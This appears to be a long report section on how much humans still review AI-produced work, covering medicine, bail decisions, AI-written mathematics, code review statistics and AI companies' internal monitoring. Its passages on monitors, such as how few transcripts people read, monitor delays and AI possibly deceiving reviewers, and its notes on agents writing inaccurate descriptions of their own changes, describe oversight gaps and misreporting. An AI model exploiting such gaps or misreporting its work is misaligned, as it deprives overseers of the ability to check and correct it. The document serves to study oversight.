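If Lee's argument from context is right, reviewers will keep adding information however good the AI becomes. Researchers have measured this directly in a few settings and found that reviewers do have information the AI lacks, but also that they often overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

The radiology experiment varied whether radiologists could see the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Radiologists made better assessments when they had the history, but access to the AI did not reliably help. This supports Lee only up to a point, because a hospital could give a newer AI system the same history, and the radiologist would then lose that advantage.

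*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Rohan Alur and colleagues, 2023) tested whether doctors use information that a standard hospital risk score lacks, including information they might not be able to put into words. The study looked at emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. It paired patients with matching score inputs and checked whether doctors' decisions to admit one and not the other still predicted how the patients fared. If the doctors knew nothing beyond those inputs, their choices within each pair should have been no better than chance. The choices were informative, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors overall. A person can therefore be less accurate than an algorithm and still have useful information that the algorithm lacks.

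A reviewer who has such information must also know when to act on it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better. This is probably the best single measurement of what human discretion adds, and it counts against giving every reviewer a veto. However, it suggests that an organisation could gain a lot by recording overrides and finding out whose improve decisions. The algorithm was a simple statistical tool, and even the best judges might have less to add to a language model that reads the whole case file.

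Sometimes the missing context is what a word means. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He had relied on a website that listed them as open. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he personally did not know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published. A reviewer could have checked every line of those solutions without discovering that the problems had been solved before. However, Bloom could have made his own expertise unnecessary here by explaining on the website what "open" meant.

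There is much less evidence on unstated goals, such as the one Lee's chief executive remembers when she sees the blueprint. Some Claude Code users presumably reject an agent's plan because seeing it makes them realise what they want, but nobody has published how often this happens. To measure it, researchers would have to ask people to write down their goals in advance, then count how often a good plan leads them to add one. An AI could also draw out these goals by asking questions or showing rough drafts, but the person would still have to respond.

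### Can a client check work that she could not do?

The reviewers discussed so far were professionals judging work in their own field, but managers often have to approve work they could not do themselves. John Wentworth, who writes about AI safety as johnswentworth, argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that this usually goes badly. He was writing about the hope that AI would solve *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, but his argument applies to any client who hires an expert.

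Wentworth began with a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, but the client doesn't understand. A less honest expert could take the money and produce something that looked right. The client can't solve this problem by hiring a better expert, because it takes expertise to recognise one. She also can't improve by trial and error, because she may never learn that the work is bad. Wentworth proposes that the client learn the subject, and he thinks even partial knowledge helps.

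Jonathan Paulson, a commenter, replied that this "proves way too much". He said people outsource mental work all the time, because it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it. Wentworth answered that when outsourcing succeeds, it is usually because the client could have done the work, the product is fairly standard, or the client only wants to keep up appearances. Paulson pointed out that the head of Boeing could not design a modern plane. Wentworth suspected that Boeing's planes were therefore far from optimal. That is hard to test, and the planes fly even if he is right.

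Other commenters tried to say when checking is easy. One noted that the Moon landing was very hard, but anyone could see that it had happened. Simon Fischer said that software is similar, since a client can click through an app to see whether it works. Wentworth said that his uncle, who runs a septic-tank business, hired someone to build an app to track customers. His uncle could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but only after paying for it, and he still couldn't tell which developer would have done better.

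Fischer also appealed to computer science, where many problems, such as sudoku puzzles, have solutions that are much easier to check than to find. Wentworth replied that computer scientists start with a precisely stated problem, while clients often don't know how to state theirs. He seems right, and stating the problem is what a non-expert most needs help with. A chief executive may be able to confirm that a factory plan meets every requirement on her list, but not that the list is complete.

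Wentworth conceded that experts can partly compensate for a client's ignorance, because they can tell when other experts are making mistakes. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, for example, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. This matters a lot for ordinary organisations, where a chief executive who doesn't understand drainage can employ an engineer who does. Expert help is less useful if the AI's work is too advanced for any available expert, or if the AI is trying to deceive them. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended the principle that checking is easier than inventing, but thought that relying on it would require strong protection against deception by AI, which nobody yet knows how to build.

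### Experts who had already studied the question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what experts add under unusually favourable conditions. The team gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate computing credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

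The agents did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. In one case the agent had tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals, failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He had spent months on the same question, so he was well placed to see how much the agent had left untried.

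AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, whose main contribution was to judge which faults were fatal. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it criticised the hand-picked examples that the human experts also considered a serious flaw. But it listed such flaws next to many minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

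This is good evidence that human review was still worth having for this kind of work, but it comes from two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers were good judges or would have rejected any paper. The experts were also still better than the AI, so the result does not show what happens once they no longer are.

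Most reviewers also know much less about the question than these authors did. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. An organisation that relies on a few hours of a busy expert's time should expect reliability closer to that of the NeurIPS committees.

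### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics comes closer to a case where the AI is better than its reviewers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on problems that it said an unreleased model had solved or partly solved. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the published results into 372 families. A panel of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse the results.

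A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on a construction from the first, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements and citations. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the issues in an internal audit.

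These 17 manuscripts are about 2 percent of the total, but that figure counts only faults found within a day, so it is not an estimate of the error rate. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that no computer has checked.

About 42 percent of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A person or an AI translates the theorem and its proof into code, and the software checks that each step follows from the previous ones. Fatigue and the author's reputation don't affect this check. A reviewer can then skip the proof and check only that the theorem in the code matches the one in the paper. This is the best real example of Fischer's point that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one.

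It also supports Wentworth's reply, because reviewers have since found many of the problems in the translation. A November post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, which found that the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. The blog notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to mean that the main theorem had been checked would have been wrong in roughly one case out of eight.

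A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but not the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

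Reviewers have had more trouble with papers they cannot follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) recounts how one mathematician told a colleague that a paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that a journal editor would have rejected it. The colleague asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results, and the model called it a serious hallucination. Without an expert who understands the proof, it is hard to know whether the model was right. OpenAI has held back a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

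Researchers can check a result quickly when it is famous enough. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports that researchers verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about a week after a mathematician at Anthropic, who had obtained it with Claude, announced it. If that holds up, it is extraordinarily fast for a problem that had been open for 167 years. But few of the 722 manuscripts will attract that much attention. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own research, although nobody had yet verified it and he did not know whether anyone understood it. Mathematicians who build on such a proof risk passing on any error it contains, just as one wrong sign invalidated two other manuscripts in October.

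## What has happened to human review of software?

People still review most changes to software, even when an AI wrote them. But at the company with the most detailed records, they now review a smaller share of changes, and both there and in open-source AI projects they comment on less of the code. AI reviewers have taken over part of the work, but it is unclear whether they find the errors that people used to find, because the records show who approved a change but not what the reviewer missed.

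Software is the best place to test the two sides' predictions. Developers routinely reviewed one another's code long before AI wrote any of it, and most projects keep a dated record of every proposed change, comment and approval. Developers also adopted AI early, and in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey more than 70 percent said they used it daily. However, review is unusually easy to drop in software, because a company can test a change automatically and often undo it within minutes. A decline in software review would therefore not show that hospitals or builders will also review less.

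### How code review works

A developer or a coding agent copies the project's code to a separate *branch* and edits it there. The pull request shows the proposed changes line by line beside the old version. Other developers read it, comment on particular lines and ask for corrections. Once an authorized person approves the change, a developer or an automatic rule merges it into the main version, which the company later releases. If the change causes trouble, someone can *revert* it by merging a second change that undoes the first.

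Many companies set up their code repositories so that nobody can merge a change without another person's approval. The record shows when a reviewer approved the change and what she wrote about it, but not whether she read the change.

Code review had flaws before AI. In the 2015 paper *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford argued from experience at Microsoft that reviews often miss faults that should have stopped a change. Still, in a 2014 study of three large projects, McIntosh and colleagues linked low participation in review to more defects after release. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among the people who will have to repair it.

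### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced a "2× mandate" for engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit engineers' spending on AI tools. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

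The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and by the end about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. Total pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

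The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 percent to 68 percent. The share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19 percent to about 84 percent. People still reviewed more pull requests than before, because the total roughly tripled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were roughly 310 by the end. The number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 210, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 100.

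Reviews also became less likely to include written comments. The share of pull requests on which a person commented in review fell from about 39 percent to about 21 percent, while the share with only a silent approval, meaning one without a comment, stayed at about half. Almost all of the decline in human review was therefore in reviews that leave evidence that someone read the code. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals by the end.

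A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. A two-line correction may need no comment, and an AI reviewer may already have raised the point a person would have. But the changes were getting longer and reviewers had more of them to read, so at least some of the extra approvals probably came from people who had not read carefully.

Reviewers at this company do not seem to have approved changes without careful review because they trusted AI. When the researchers compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9 percent more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review with AI-generated code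 than with human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests. The company's reviewers probably ran short of time, which needs a different remedy from deference.

Waiting times support this explanation. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of changes that received a commented review took at least 63 hours from first edit to completion. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Amdahl's law would lead one to expect such delays when writing becomes faster and reading does not. The figure for all changes recovered much more, but mainly because more changes bypassed careful human review. Late in the study, the company began to let some changes through after an AI review and automatic approval.

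The case supports Bengio and colleagues' prediction that firms will cut back on verification, but only partly supports their explanation. The immediate pressure came from a target that the company set itself, and the study does not measure whether the company would have lost business by moving more slowly. The target counted merged changes regardless of how carefully anyone had reviewed them, so a manager who watched only that number would have seen the success but not its effect on review.

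### What a stable revert rate can hide

The most obvious signs of quality at the company barely changed. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-labelled change than after merging another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they may simply have been busier. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, since a wave of serious failures would probably have led to more reverts.

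These measures could easily miss a slow decline. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. When fewer people read the code, fewer may notice the fault. Those who do may prefer to repair it rather than undo the change, especially when an agent can write the repair in minutes. The researchers estimate that AI use increased bug-fix pull requests per developer by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and badly organised code may slow every later change without ever causing a failure.

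Even if the revert rate stays constant, the number of reverts rises as a company makes more changes. If 1 percent of changes are reverts, a company that goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,000 goes from 10 reverts a month to 30. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each fault does before someone removes it.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that agents' changes to public projects were later fixed more often than people's changes. The study took changes merged in the first half of 2025 and searched for later changes to the same files. Human annotators and an AI judge then decided whether each later change fixed a fault in the earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.7 percent of the agents' changes had a verified fix, compared with 2.3 percent of the human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes.

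Most of the agents' changes in this study needed no such fix, and about 70 percent of the fixes came from the same agent product that had made the mistake. The study does not show whether human review would have caught these mistakes earlier, and current agents are much stronger than those of early 2025. But the study suggests that He and colleagues' quality measures could miss a real difference, because this kind of fix can be made without a revert.

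### Did public projects start reviewing more?

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also report that 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. The figure comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same public projects. The agents' pull requests came from AIDev, a dataset other researchers had collected from the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025. Duma and colleagues found that most AI-generated pull requests got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing when there was any.

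GitHub's records can miss human review, because a developer who runs an agent may read its work on her own screen before she merges it. The records can also make human activity look more like review than it is. Duma and colleagues found that people in these conversations were often steering the agent rather than giving a separate evaluation. Someone who tells an agent to fix a failing test, for example, may not have read the code.

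A later study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), found that the gap was closing. (Shyam Agarwal, who also worked on the company study, is not the economist from the fact-checking experiment.) The researchers collected the full history of pull requests in a sample of public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for people's pull requests, which stayed at about 14 percent.

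This is the best evidence in the software record for Lee's side. Developers who at first merged agents' work unchecked apparently came to treat it much like a colleague's. The researchers share this interpretation, but the trend could also have arisen because larger and more careful projects started using agents. Their data cannot separate the two explanations.

Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about the result because it depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine the work, while 21.5 percent of human pull requests similarly lacked independent review. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. She may be as good as anyone at catching a typing error, but probably not at catching a mistake in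 her own instructions, because she thought they were right.

They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real, since a project can start requiring human review of every agent's pull request while its reviewers become less attentive, much as the testers of Claude Code did during a session. Because these findings disagree, Agarwal and colleagues spent most of the paper on what developers write about review. They used thousands of blog posts and Reddit threads to build a theory that AI can make review better or worse, depending on the team's expertise and how it organises the work. The theory is plausible, but it consists of hypotheses based on people's opinions, not measurements.

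### Open-source AI projects

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured how often people reviewed changes and how much they wrote. They wanted evidence for a proposal to test whether AI researchers understand the work they approve. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 across 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI.

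The researchers counted a merged pull request as reviewed only if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it. For pull requests without signs of AI use, the review rate was about 78 percent in early 2024 and 79 percent in June 2026. For those with signs of AI use, it was 71 percent in June 2026. When the researchers weighted projects by their number of regular contributors, the two rates were almost identical. The gap therefore seems to come from a limited number of projects that merge many AI-written changes.

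Comments fell much more sharply. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about 4 comments per thousand lines of changed code. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 for changes without signs of AI use and 1.4 for changes with them. Much of the drop reflects pull requests becoming much longer. The monthly figures imply that comments per reviewed pull request fell by about a quarter, from about 1.4 in early 2024 to about 1.1 in June 2026, whether or not there were signs of AI use. The line counts also include machine-generated files, which may need no comments.

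Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in about 17 percent of pull requests by the end of the study period, but many AI tools leave no trace. The group counted as human must therefore include a good deal of AI-written code, which makes the comparison between the two groups less reliable than the overall trend.

Review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20 percent in June 2026. By then such accounts produced about 15 percent of merged changes, up from 5 percent. But in projects that were active throughout the study, people reviewed 44 percent of these accounts' changes in June 2026, so much of the decline came from projects entering the sample. Bodkin and colleagues call the accounts "fleet operators", but they selected them by volume alone and did not check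 whether the accounts used AI. Some may run fleets of coding agents, and others may use older scripts for routine updates.

### Why the figures differ

The studies appear to contradict one another partly because they use different samples, periods and definitions.

| Source | Pull requests | Period | Share without human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, as cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Agents' pull requests on public GitHub | 2025 | 61.4% |
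| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents' merged pull requests on public GitHub | Mid-2025 to early 2026 | Over 50%, falling towards 14% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged pull requests with signs of AI use in open-source AI projects | June 2026 | 29% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged pull requests from high-volume accounts in the same projects | June 2026 | 80% |
| He and colleagues | All pull requests at one company | January 2024 to April 2026 | 11%, rising to 32% |

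The 61.4 percent figure fits the early part of Agarwal and colleagues' trend, so it is a poor guide to 2026. Bodkin and colleagues' 29 percent is higher than the 14 percent that agents were approaching in the broader GitHub sample, but their definition is stricter. Under it, a developer who uses AI to write a change and opens the pull request herself counts as the author, so her own reading of the change does not count as review.

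The company reviewed nearly everything until the volume became too great, while public projects at first merged many agents' changes without any record that a person had looked at them. Excluding the high-volume accounts, the most recent figures suggest that between about a seventh and a third of changes now go in without human review. Most changes in those figures therefore still seem to be reviewed, but none of these studies measured the detection rate.

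Commercial data are consistent with the company study, though they are weak evidence on their own. Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work, compared each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use, covering 22,000 developers in total. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports Faros's finding that the median time in review rose by 441.5 percent and that pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3 percent. Faros benefits when managers worry about these problems, and a rise of 31.3 percent could mean a change from 10 percent to 13 percent of pull requests, or from 40 percent to more than 50.

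### What do AI reviewers catch?

An AI reviewer typically reads a pull request within minutes and comments on particular lines. In the company study, AI reviewers checked more pull requests than people did, but they were much rarer on public GitHub. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents and found an AI review on 8.8 percent of them. The share may well be higher now, because most of the measured growth occurred in 2025 and the paper's method misses AI reviewers that leave no signature.

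One clear advantage of AI reviewers is that they don't get tired. In Anthropic's test of planted commands, an AI reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. But a command that deletes a database is dangerous in almost any project, so a reviewer can recognize the danger without knowing much about the project. Many serious software faults are in code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing, such as sending a refund to the wrong customer, and a reviewer has to know what the company wanted to find them.

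Earlier research on AI code reviewers is not very encouraging. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite studies in which developers accepted only a minority of suggestions from CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, and adopted AI suggestions far less often than human ones. Some AI comments also had no basis in the code they described. However, these results do not show what share of faults AI reviewers catch. A reviewer that raises nine trivial complaints and finds one disastrous fault would have a low acceptance rate but could still be valuable to a company.

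As AI reviewers replace people, it matters more whether they share the code author's blind spots. In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, 84 percent of the agents' pull requests that had an AI review had one from the same product that wrote the code. The product may use a different model or different instructions for reviewing, so this does not prove that it repeats its own mistakes. Using a different product does not guarantee different mistakes either. In a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, when two language models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of tests. The study used test questions, not code reviews, but there is no obvious reason why code reviews would be different.

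The author and the reviewer can also rely on the same wrong information. An agent usually writes a description of its own change, and a study by Gong and colleagues, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that these descriptions are occasionally wrong. A reviewer that relies on the description may check the code against a false account of what it does. If the developer's original instructions were mistaken, an AI reviewer may confirm that the agent followed them without catching the mistake.

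The number of errors that get through review depends on whether AI review adds to human review or replaces it. Suppose a batch of changes contains 100 serious errors, of which an AI reviewer catches 70 percent and a careful person catches 50 percent. If both review the changes and their mistakes are independent, about 15 errors get past both. If the person approves whatever the AI has passed, 30 get through. If the AI reviewer also shares the author's blind spots and catches only 40 percent, 60 get through, more than the 50 the careful person would have missed alone. At He and colleagues' company, AI review partly replaced human review, and the human review that remained had fewer comments.

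To find out which of these cases it is closest to, the company could plant known faults, as Anthropic did with commands. It could also look back at every serious defect and record who had reviewed the change, an approach Bodkin and colleagues describe from work by Chan and colleagues. Looking back takes time because the defects have to be discovered first, but it would be far more informative than counting reverts.

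### What happens when projects close or replace pull requests?

By June 2026, AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents, including company announcements, project policies and essays, to see how developers proposed to handle the volume. Twenty-two came from companies that sell infrastructure or review tools, so the collection is a better guide to which ideas exist than to how common each one is. Projects most often reported responding by restricting who may submit changes.

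Ladybird, a web browser project, now accepts code only from its own maintainers. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. According to its policy, agents removed the effort that used to limit poor contributions. The maintainers of the Rust programming language allow AI-written changes only under strict conditions, including disclosure and prior arrangement, and reviewers may close pull requests that break the rules. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, bans agents from acting in its online spaces without human approval.

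An organisation with too much to review can accept less work instead of reviewing each piece less carefully. Bengio and colleagues' warning and Lee's reply both omit this option. Volunteers who maintain a browser can do this fairly easily because they have no quota of contributions to meet. It was harder for a company that had promised to double its merged pull requests. Accepting less work has a drawback even for volunteers, since outsiders get fewer chances to show that they are competent and eventually become maintainers.

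OpenAI also closed the repository for its Codex agent to outside code contributions, but gave a different reason, saying that implementing a change is fairly easy with Codex's help. If so, outsiders can still contribute by describing problems, but OpenAI has little need for their code. The policy does not show how carefully OpenAI's own staff review the code they produce.

Zed, which makes a code editor, has gone further and turned off pull requests for a tool called Delta. Developers write, review and merge changes inside conversations with coding agents. A reviewer can open a side conversation with her own working copy of the code, ask the agent to explain or revise something, and leave comments that stay attached to the code as it changes. By 16 September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes to Delta this way. Human review has moved into these conversations, so a researcher who counted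 comments on pull requests would find none. If many projects follow Zed, Faros's figure for unreviewed changes could rise even if people kept reading every change.

Being able to question the agent that wrote a change could help a reviewer understand the change quickly. It could also make her depend on the agent's explanation of its own work, which is a poor way to discover what the agent misunderstood. Treude and Baltes found no test of whether such conversations help people find defects. They plan an experiment in which developers review the same kinds of changes with the code alone, with the original prompt, with a short explanation or with the full record of the agent's session.

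Very few of the documents propose that people stop reading code altogether. Four suggest reviewing the instructions to the agent instead of the code it writes, and only one proposes dropping both pull requests and human review. Research has at least one working example, *autoresearch*, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents repeatedly run experiments on training a small language model and nobody reviews the intermediate results. The agents work on a single graphics processor, so a mistake wastes little more than computing time. A mistake in payment software can do more harm. Neither Treude and Baltes nor Bodkin and colleagues report measurements of how often serious faults reach users when people stop reading the code.

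## How much do the AI companies themselves still review?

People at the leading AI companies still choose the research goals and decide which models to train and release, but they have handed much of the checking below that level to other AI systems. At Anthropic, people read at most about one in a million transcripts of what its agents do. That figure covers only monitoring. Evidence on how much finished code or research people examine before the company uses it comes mainly from employees' remarks, some of which describe a workplace where people have largely stopped reading code.

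### A hard test for human review

If competition can end human review, it should probably do so first at the companies that build the most capable AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A lead may also be worth more in AI than in other industries, because a company can use its best model to build the next one.

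AI companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else gets them, so human reviewers will probably lose their advantage over AI at these companies first. The companies also know the risk, since their executives publicly warn that people could lose control of AI.

But the companies are unusual. Much of their work is code and short experiments, which they can often rerun or undo. They also sell coding agents, so they have a commercial reason to show that agents need little supervision. Lee would therefore be strongly supported if human review survives at these companies, but hospitals and banks might keep it even if AI companies don't.

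### What the companies have handed over

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers the public evidence on how much AI research and development the companies now delegate to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues call this delegation "Handoff" and divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Handoff is complete when no person directs, performs, reviews or authorises anything. The paper comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

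AI companies have gone furthest in delegating execution to AI, which includes writing code, preparing training data and supplying the feedback models learn from. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026 and more than 90 percent by November. By August, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in research, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday.

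The 90 percent figure for code is easy to confuse with a 90 percent figure for research work. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues credit the code figure to Anthropic's September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but in their main text they credit it to Anthropic's November announcement of two new models. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the 90 percent in the September post is the share of research work in which AI at least "collaborates" with people. Neither figure shows whether anyone reviewed the work.

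Anthropic also reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises and corrects it and approves the result. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

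In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the 26 percent to mean that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI. The figure doesn't support this, because a person still approves the results of work that Claude leads. They are more careful in the main text, where they describe decision-making as the least advanced part of Handoff.

### One transcript in a million

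The public figures on review are mostly about monitoring. Anthropic runs two monitors, both AI systems, on its most-used internal platform. The online monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. The offline monitor examines transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week. Further automated review narrows these to about 50, which go to people.

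People therefore see one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Anthropic says that the offline monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags imply between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week. The share that people see is between

50 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.00005 percent

and

50 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.0001 percent.

Pistillo and colleagues get the same result, although their summary gives the much looser "less than 0.01%".

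The share is so small partly because the transcripts seem to be short. About 30,000 agents were working on the platform at any one time, so each of the 50 to 100 million weekly transcripts would cover only three to six minutes of work on average. A person may learn little about a project from reading one of its transcripts, and may follow a project closely without ever opening one.

Anthropic could not raise the share much by hiring. At five minutes each, reading 50 million transcripts a week would take about 100,000 full-time employees, and the company has just over 3,500, according to Inc. Russia. So it has to rely on AI to choose what people read, which works only if the AI chooses well and the people recognise problems when they see them.

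There is little public evidence on either point. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent transcripts to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who read what the monitors flag. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of this human review or of the AI summaries that precede it. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

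Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 OpenAI post that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the company's internal coding sessions went to a person for review, at least ten times Anthropic's share. This doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful, because the two companies may count sessions differently and OpenAI's figure is about five months older.

Monitoring can also come too late. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic but produced its results about 30 minutes after a session ended. By then, someone might already have merged the code. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop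 the run.

### Who reads the finished work?

A company that monitors every action and reads only 50 transcripts a week would have the same monitoring figures whether its engineers checked every code change before merging it or merged all the code unread.

A monitor that looks for misbehaviour may also overlook honest mistakes. If an agent uses the wrong statistical test and concludes that a new training method works, it has broken no rule, and its transcript may look ordinary. Someone who understood the experiment could find the mistake by reading the result.

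Published data on this kind of review is hard to find. The closest is a 2026 statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. This suggests a high review rate but doesn't give the detection rate. Bodkin and colleagues write that no leading AI company has published a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce.

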